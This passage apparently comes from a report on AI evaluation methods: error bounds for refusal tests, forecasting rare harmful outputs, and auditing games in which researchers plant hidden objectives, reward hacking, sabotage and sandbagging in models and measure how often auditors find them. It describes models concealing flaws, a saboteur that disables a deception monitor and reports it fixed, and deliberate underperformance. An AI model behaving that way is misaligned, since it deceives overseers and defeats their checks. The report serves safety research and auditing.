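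Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, a technique widely used in other fields. Like the item response theory in the previous section, it estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. When its assumptions fit, it gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does. It requires more assumptions about the data, but provides ways to check some of them.

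The technique can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions. The averages alone don't show these differences. A developer could look for the kinds of table question that models get wrong, but a model that answers a logic question correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

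In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers made inconsistency their main criticism of the draft. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They use "reliability" to describe the AI system, such as whether it behaves the same way each time, rather than the test. But when a system is erratic, one run of a test is a poor guide to the next.

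The researchers found that the same agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps) often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their results preliminary and acknowledge using few benchmarks. They want NIST to require several runs of each task, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Running each task five times, as they did, would make an expensive agent test roughly five times as expensive.

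### What a test with no failures can show

If the model refuses every request, the formula gives a standard error of zero, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. A different calculation avoids the mistake of treating this as proof that the model always refuses.

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of happening:

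(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 500 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is about 0.6%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

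This bound is too low when its assumptions fail. If the 3,000 requests are 300 requests each worded in ten ways, and the model treats each group of ten alike, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If instead the grader misses one failure in five, a clean result is more likely and the bound rises to 0.125%, or up to 12,500 failures in ten million uses.

The tests also have to resemble real use. A bound measured on harmful requests applies only to such requests, which may be a small share of what people ask. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. For hateful or toxic content, they combined a refusal rate of 95.1% for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with an estimate that 0.14% of real conversations involve such content. This gave about seven unrefused requests per 100,000 queries of all kinds. That rate may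 be acceptable for a mild harm, but even one failure could be too many when the instructions could help someone cause mass casualties.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they look at how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure a request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will draw out the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100 and complies once, one attempt would probably record a refusal, but many attempts would reveal a probability of about 1%.

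Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a threshold ψ falls approximately in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to a larger number of requests.

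To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose that the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Those chances are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is about 5% for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000, even though nobody has yet seen such a request.

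To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used small subsets as the test and the remainder to simulate deployment. They tested Claude models from 2024 and versions of those models without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% were that close.

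The new method's average error was still a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even a large relative error could be a small absolute one. The direction of the error also matters for safety. The new method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

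Small risks also add up across different requests, as they do across repeated attempts at the same request. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the behaviour, the chance that at least one triggers it is about 63%.

In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword because they could calculate it without generating thousands of answers, but a model can give dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they repeatedly generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

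The method also assumes that test requests come from the same source as real ones. An attacker who studies the model's refusals and adapts would break that assumption, as would users who find a new purpose for the model. Because the forecast depends on only ten requests, an unusual sample can also distort it. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold. Going from 3,000 tests to ten million uses would be an extrapolation of more than 3,000-fold, and no one has checked these forecasts that far out.

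### Harnesses, graders and faulty questions

A larger sample reduces random error but not error that pushes every result in the same direction. The harness is a common source of such error. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI-designed features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

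Both figures are valid. The standard harness suits comparisons between models from different companies, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score. The higher figure better indicates what the model can do with software built for it. If the test measured a dangerous capability, a regulator who saw only the standard score could seriously underestimate what a well-equipped user might do.

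How a tester counts cheating can also change a score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 programming tasks properly, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by finding and copying the answers. A tester who counts cheating as failure reports 50%. Counting it as success gives 70%, and leaving out the affected tasks gives 62.5%. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so a reader needs to know how cheating was counted as well as the score.

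Faulty test items can make a correct answer fail. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare models. As Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. Because the flawed checks lower scores while prior exposure can raise them, nobody can correct the total without examining the individual problems.

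Errors in the answer key can distort some measurements more than others. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, while measuring whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. An agent that solved a task correctly and expressed confidence would look overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost all of the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved.

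### When different teams test the same model

Two competent teams can make different choices about all these matters. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is an attempt to agree on common practice. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its members and outside experts discussed automated tests in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) described the outcome as a preliminary consensus that reflected much of NIST's own work. The network published its guide in July 2026, building on AI 800-2, which it still cited as a draft.

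In the guide, the network distinguishes between producing a model's answers and scoring them. Testers should score every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. They should keep the prompts constant to compare models under identical conditions, but may need to adapt them to find out the most each model can do. The network asks testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

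Keeping the two steps separate also helps explain a disagreement. Suppose two teams put the same 500 requests to the same model and report refusal rates of 96% and 88%. The model's randomness is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Each team could grade the other's recorded answers. If both teams count 96% refusals in the first set and 88% in the second, the graders agree, and the difference comes from how the teams obtained the answers. They could then exchange system prompts, and then harnesses, until the difference disappears. Laboratories in other fields use similar comparisons, some organised by NIST, to find out how closely their measurements agree.

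The network's guide mainly covers capability tests that use existing questions. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of safeguards, propensity tests and studies of how much a model helps its users, so the hypothetical refusal test would fall outside its scope. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other guidance.

### Rules for reproducing safety claims

Another team can repeat a test only if it knows what the first team did. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the most serious consequences in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. A claim that a model provides no dangerous help with weapons may come with just a paragraph of prose, rather than the code and data that may accompany a paper on image recognition.

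They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as an unusually open case. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because parts of the risk assessment remained secret and many of the capability tests relied on internal methods.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of safety claims with every relevant paper. For each claim, authors would list its scope, the materials needed to check it and the main uncertainties. The strength of each claim would depend on who could examine those materials.

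| Access | Requirement | What the claim could support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Enough material for anyone to rerun the test | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, and not a claim that a model is safe to release |

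Publishing tests for dangerous abilities could help people misuse those abilities, a risk the controlled level is meant to address. Developers may also train later models on the published questions, deliberately or not. The network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to make this less likely, but that conflicts with letting everyone rerun the test. Confidential review would avoid much of the conflict if reviewers could run the questions themselves instead of just reading the developer's account of the results.

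Authors might also claim secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting reviewers challenge the chosen level of access, and a paper whose main finding depended on restricted material would not qualify as an empirical safety paper. Their proposal covers only research submitted to the conference, so a developer that publishes a safety claim on its own website would not have to follow the rules, even if it relied on that claim to release a model.

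## How often audits find flaws that are known to be there

Reproducing an audit exactly may reveal little about the model, because a method that misses a flaw once may miss it every time. The most direct way to test auditors is to plant a flaw for them to find. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a particular flaw, and a separate group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Researchers often call the flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

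Repeated games measure the auditors' detection rate (the share of flawed models they identify) and false alarm rate (the share of sound models they report as flawed). The games must therefore include sound models, and the auditors must not know which ones they are. If every model had a flaw, an auditor who always reported one would always be right. Auditors who know a flaw exists can also keep looking until they find it, but in a real audit they have to decide when to stop.

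Ideally, a sound model resembles its flawed partner in everything except the flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five such pairs. The flawed model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. For example, one stopped warning users about clear dangers in their plans. Its partner saw the same prompts in training but always gave the warning. The researchers tried ten known attacks for drawing out hidden behaviour and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. The flawed models and their partners misbehaved at rates too similar to tell apart. Without the sound partners for comparison, someone could have mistaken the flawed models' misbehaviour for successful detection.

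### One hidden objective and four teams

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in how training scores its answers instead of doing what the developers want. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

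Three of the four teams found the objective, a detection rate of 75%. But all four examined the same model, so the rate reflects how hard that one objective was to find. All four teams, or none, might have found a different flaw. The game also cannot provide a false alarm rate, because it did not include a model without a flaw.

Games with human auditors are hard to run at scale. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) explains that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible.

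### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

A hypothetical example shows why the small number of trials matters. Suppose auditors examine four planted-flaw models, each with a different flaw, and find three of the flaws. Their method also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, and 10% of all models have a serious hidden flaw. The chance that a model is flawed after a clean audit is:

P(flawed | clean) = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

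If the share of models with a flaw (b) is 10%, the detection rate (d) is 75% and the false alarm rate (f) is 5%, an audit of 1,000 models catches 75 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound ones. It clears the other 880, of which 25, or about 2.8%, are flawed. Of the 120 it flags, 75 are flawed, so a developer would need to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

The 2.8% depends heavily on the share of real models that have serious hidden flaws, which nobody knows. If half of all models were flawed, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit would be about 21%. In both cases, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.25/0.95 here, or about a quarter.

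But four trials are too few to establish that the detection rate is 75%. A standard way to find the range of plausible rates is to ask how low the true rate could be while leaving a 2.5% chance of at least three successes in four, and how high it could be while leaving a 2.5% chance of at most three:

4d³(1 − d) + d⁴ = 0.025, which gives d ≈ 19.4%

1 − d⁴ = 0.025, which gives d ≈ 99.4%

With a detection rate of 19.4%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8.6%. With a rate of 99.4%, it lowers the chance to less than 0.1%. Three successes in four trials could therefore come from an audit that is nearly useless or nearly perfect. If the auditors found 75 flaws in 100 trials, the range for the detection rate would narrow to 65–83%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean audit would be about 2–4%.

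Those 100 trials would need to cover many different flaws. Having 100 teams audit the same model would give a precise estimate of how often auditors find its flaw, but little information about how often they find other flaws.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat the same auditing game many times because each run starts without memory of the answer. Anthropic built three kinds of auditing agent and tested each on models with planted flaws.

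An investigator agent played the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. It could chat with the model, analyse data, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. In one run, the agent used these tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game, so an auditor without access to them would have been at a serious disadvantage.

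A second agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This task is easier than an open-ended audit because the agent knows what to look for. The 88% figure also doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms.

A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because there were only ten behaviours, the plausible range for its detection rate is wide, about 35% to 93%. It also produced many transcripts that might have been worrying, and a person had to read them to decide which were.

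The 13% and 42% are not good estimates of what human auditors would achieve, because the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not. Anthropic also both developed and tested the investigator on Marks and colleagues' game, so the results may not carry over to other models. Agents are more useful for comparing auditing tools, because researchers can give the same agent different tools and see how its success rate changes.

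### Comparing tools on 56 planted-flaw models

Sheshadri and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger set of models. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but gave other people normal feedback. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy. Others flattered users or cheated on impossible programming problems.

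The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional assistant had displayed the behaviour. At this stage, many of the models admitted to the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on conversations did so in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents in response to about 51%.

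Further training taught the models to conceal their behaviour. The milder form used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. After the stronger training, the confession rates fell to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two forms of concealment training produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and 12 of them added one other tool. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an AI judge decided whether any was right.

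| Extra tool | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

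Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the auditor has chosen. All three can reveal information the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. None of them helped until the researchers added a second AI model to generate varied prompts and run them automatically.

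User sampling worked especially well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. When made to write a user's message, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed this clue and tried different employers, which revealed the favouritism. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while the agent with ordinary chat rarely found it.

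Better tools did not always produce better audits. The agent never used basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report problems it did not have, and the agent wasted time pursuing them. In the model that cheated on programming, one interpretability tool revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, which a test of the tool alone would have missed.

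The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% for models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, but on the hardest group no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

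None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula for a clean audit, because every model had a flaw and the agent had to make guesses instead of deciding whether to clear the model. A real auditor who submitted ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would create a lot of work for the developer. The experiment also covered only 14 behaviours, so the 896 investigations behind each single-tool row are closer to 14 large clusters than to 896 independent trials.

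Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent, and Anthropic has released a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Other groups can use them to compare methods without building their own. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. Those assessments could use models of this kind, but they would need new flaws because anyone can look up the published ones.

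### False alarms on sound models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's own auditing process. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade auditors. The test also included two versions with no planted flaw.

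An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. One of the researchers, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classify the five models, and he got all five right. He thought each saboteur was more than 97% likely to be trying to harm the company, and each sound model less than 50% likely. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the monitor's ability to detect deception and then reported the problem as fixed.

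Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five models are too few to establish either error rate. At 95% confidence, finding three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing two sound models out of two with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

One of the sound models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which would have led to further investigation in a real audit. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on how suspicious an auditor must be before reporting a flaw. With a lower threshold, auditors would catch more flawed models but also flag more sound ones, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

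Without the human reviewer, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including their stated intent to sabotage, and it had scored most of the transcripts correctly. But it left this evidence out of its overall summary, and the average scores did not expose the two saboteurs because all five models behaved somewhat erratically. The human found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this kind of auditing still needs a person.

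Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found much higher false alarm rates. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a model's answers to questions about itself and either described the model's hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. Some of the answers came from the ordinary Llama model, which had no planted behaviour. When the system prompt forbade this model to deny having a goal, the auditor's false alarm rate was 92% after reading 50 answers. With two other prompts, the rates were 51% and 47%.

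With a false alarm rate of 92%, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 11%, even if the auditor flagged every flawed model. In most of the false alarms, the model had invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, because the prompt demanded one. An auditor could learn to ignore such answers, but might then overlook a model that really did try to make users emotionally attached, which is one of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench.

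The experiment mainly tested a new auditing technique. The researchers trained a second model to imitate a flawed model's answers to ordinary questions, hoping the copy would pick up the flaw but hide it less well. When the prompt forbade denial, the flawed models admitted to their planted behaviour 22% of the time on average, and the copies 65% of the time. After reading only three answers, the auditor named at least the general topic of the flaw in 78% of attempts with the copies and 38% with the original models.

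When success required an exact description of the flaw, however, the auditor with 50 answers succeeded less often with the copies (49% of attempts) than with the original models (62%). It might recognise that a copy cared about animal welfare, for example, but miss that the model withheld information from people who might harm animals. Prasanna and colleagues also used their knowledge of the flaw to select the most revealing version of each copy, which a real auditor could not do. They found much smaller gains with the AuditBench models that had received the stronger concealment training.

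### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these rates come from tests on flaws that researchers planted. The main objection is that flaws arising in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find, so the rates could be badly wrong for those flaws.

There are good reasons to think that planted flaws are easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a finished model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, whereas a flaw that developed throughout training might be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the training method caused some of their saboteurs' confessions, and that a more realistic saboteur would not make them. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing model with a planted flaw reliably reasons about how to evade an audit, as a capable model with bad intentions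 might.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find. Researchers can choose a rare trigger and then train the model to hide the flaw from every method of questioning they can think of. Ordinary training need not do either. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the stronger concealment training in AuditBench left the models largely unaware of their own behaviour, so that asking them about it revealed little. The same training made the behaviour appear in strange places. When a user asked the animal-welfare model to improve a sentence about a restaurant's prices, it also asked whether the user had looked into where the ingredients came from, which made the flaw easier to notice in ordinary use.

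Because the difference could be in either direction, a failure is usually more informative than a success. An audit that misses a saboteur that doesn't try to hide will probably miss a careful one too, so Anthropic's automated agent needs improvement. The human reviewer's success shows only that the whole process meets a minimum standard.

One response to the objection is to plant flaws in several ways. A high detection rate on every type of planted-flaw model would be stronger evidence that a method also works on real flaws, but no tool in AuditBench achieved this. Since nobody knows which type best resembles future models, Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many types. Relying on a tool's lowest detection rate instead of its average would be cautious. Even the lowest rate could overstate how well the tool finds real flaws, because researchers made every type in AuditBench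 by training a flaw into a finished model.

Auditing methods have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic used automated auditing agents in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Claude 4, the agents found, among other behaviours, what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Such discoveries do not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

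Re-auditing an older model could help measure how often audits find known flaws. After a model has been in use for a year or two, people may know of flaws that its developer missed. Auditors who had not heard of these flaws could examine the original model, and researchers could count how many the auditors found.

Kane and colleagues have come closest to this with a technique called limited-parameter finetuning. They reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to display it openly than a model without one. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small share of its adjustable values change, and then compare the result with unrestricted training:

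recovered elicitability = behaviour score with a share p of values trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it cannot run any. Other researchers had found the flaw with a large automated search for prompts, but Kane and colleagues' own test prompts did not reveal it before the extra training. With p at 5%, the recovered elicitability was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had looked for but not found. The technique also distinguished Google's Gemma 3, which expresses apparent distress after several exchanges, from two models that do not.

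These flaws were real, but the test was not blind, because Kane and colleagues knew which behaviours to look for. The technique works only if the auditor can supply examples of the behaviour and retrain the model. They did not measure how often it would miss a flaw or raise a false alarm.

A proper re-audit would need auditors who did not already know about the flaw, as well as similar models without it. Human auditors might have read about the flaw, and an AI auditor might have seen it described in its training data. Prasanna and colleagues dealt with the same problem by choosing an auditor whose training data predated AuditBench. Researchers can also only use flaws that someone has already noticed, and this problem is harder to avoid. Those flaws are probably easier to find than unnoticed ones, so even a careful re-audit could overestimate how many flaws an audit would catch in a new model.

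## Whether models show their real abilities and behaviour during tests

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions correctly but could answer 70%. The cause may be weak elicitation, where the tester wrote a poor prompt or withheld a tool that a determined user would have, or sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Either way, the tester underestimates the model's ability. Evaluation awareness is a particular threat to tests of propensity, because a model that recognises a test may refuse more often or act more honestly than it would with a real user. A model that can recognise tests can also sandbag only when it is being tested.

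A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause it by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability with training that only hides it, or by training away a model's open refusals but leaving it giving quietly poor answers. A company could also hide an ability from auditors on purpose, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

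### Checking elicitation methods on a known hidden ability

A tester who has tried many prompts on an ordinary model cannot know whether a better prompt would raise the score. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt does not count if it supplies the ability itself, as when a request to translate French words comes with a French dictionary. This definition of possession makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out.

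Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows what an ordinary tester would see. A researcher can then try an elicitation method without using the password and calculate how much of the ability it recovers:

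share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a method that raises the score to 50% has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

The most effective method was further training on good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example gives the model less information. Training on one kind of problem could also recover hidden ability on other kinds. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used.

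When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. This often worked, but less reliably than training on good examples. The difference matters most for very capable models, because nobody can write good examples of a task that the model does better than any human expert. The experiments used models that are small by current standards.

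Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *The Elicitation Game*. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) groups their study with others that built password-locked models and used further training to recover what the models withheld. Such studies show whether a tester can recover a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to whether a tester can detect that a model is hiding an ability without also flagging models that aren't.

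### An auditing game for sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with an auditing game. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one ability test. Each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher on such a test when given its password, which showed that it had the ability. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. Some of the models had harmless oddities that could mislead this team.

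In a trial game with simpler models, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms. The final game was much harder. After 160 person-hours, without being allowed to retrain the models, the investigators had flagged one sandbagger and all three models that were not sandbagging. They missed the other sandbagger and were confident that it was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

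The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one sound model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Their detection rate therefore stayed at 50%, while their false alarm rate fell from 100% to 67%. Neither rate is precise, because there were only two sandbaggers and three sound models. The investigators may also have overstated their confidence, because they could win only by rating every sandbagger at least 90% likely to be one.

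In one false alarm, the investigators put the chance that a sound model was sandbagging at 95%, even though it behaved just like a small comparison model they knew to be sound. They had expected a more capable model, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result in the final game or later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers, with automated help | The answers | Missed one sandbagger and cast suspicion on sound models |
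| Trying different prompts | Ability to query the model | Unreliable; some sound models improved as much as a sandbagger |
| Probes for deception, which read internal activity | Access to the model's internals | Pointed to one sandbagger, but also gave false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Ability to retrain the model, and a correct answer | Recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also raised some sound models' scores |
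| Training on answers from a different test | Ability to retrain the model, and answers from another test | Helped with a model that sandbagged broadly, but not with one that did so selectively |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ability to retrain the model | Recovered nothing from the sandbaggers |

Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. A probe is a simple statistical model that checks a model's internal activity for a pattern, here one associated with dishonest statements. The probe gave consistently high readings for the sandbagger that the investigators missed, but they did not trust the readings enough to act on them.

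Training on one correct answer was the best method overall, but the two phases took 240 person-hours, or 48 for each model, and the investigators still ran out of time before they could train any model on the tests that involved using tools. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed the second sandbagger. An outside auditor would also need the developer's permission to retrain the model, and might not get it.

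A higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging, because training can teach new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones. In one test, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded the same way. After one demonstration, most models won or drew almost every game, since they could copy the moves. On a difficult science test, a model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points. The second sandbagger gained about 35 points from training on the test where it underperformed, although its password raised its score by only 13.

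The tester may not need to separate the two effects for some release decisions. If a single example gives a model a dangerous ability, the higher score is the more cautious estimate of what a determined user could get from it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training for now to remove any sandbagging, even though the training is a less dependable way to detect it. Detecting sandbagging still matters, because evidence that a model hides one ability is a reason to doubt its other results.

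Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal. Such a model could resist further training, or reveal its plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor might catch it. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

An approach that takes fewer resources comes from clinical psychology. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes tests psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss or similar problems. Someone who does not know the answers to 200 questions with four options each should get about 50 right by guessing. A guesser would score 30 or lower less than once in 1,000 attempts, so someone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

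When researchers told small AI models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. On a four-option test with evenly spread correct answers, a model that always chooses option A will score about 25%, the same as guessing. Checking for scores below chance would not detect this model, or one that lowers its score from 80% to 50%, which is still far above chance.

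### How well models recognise tests

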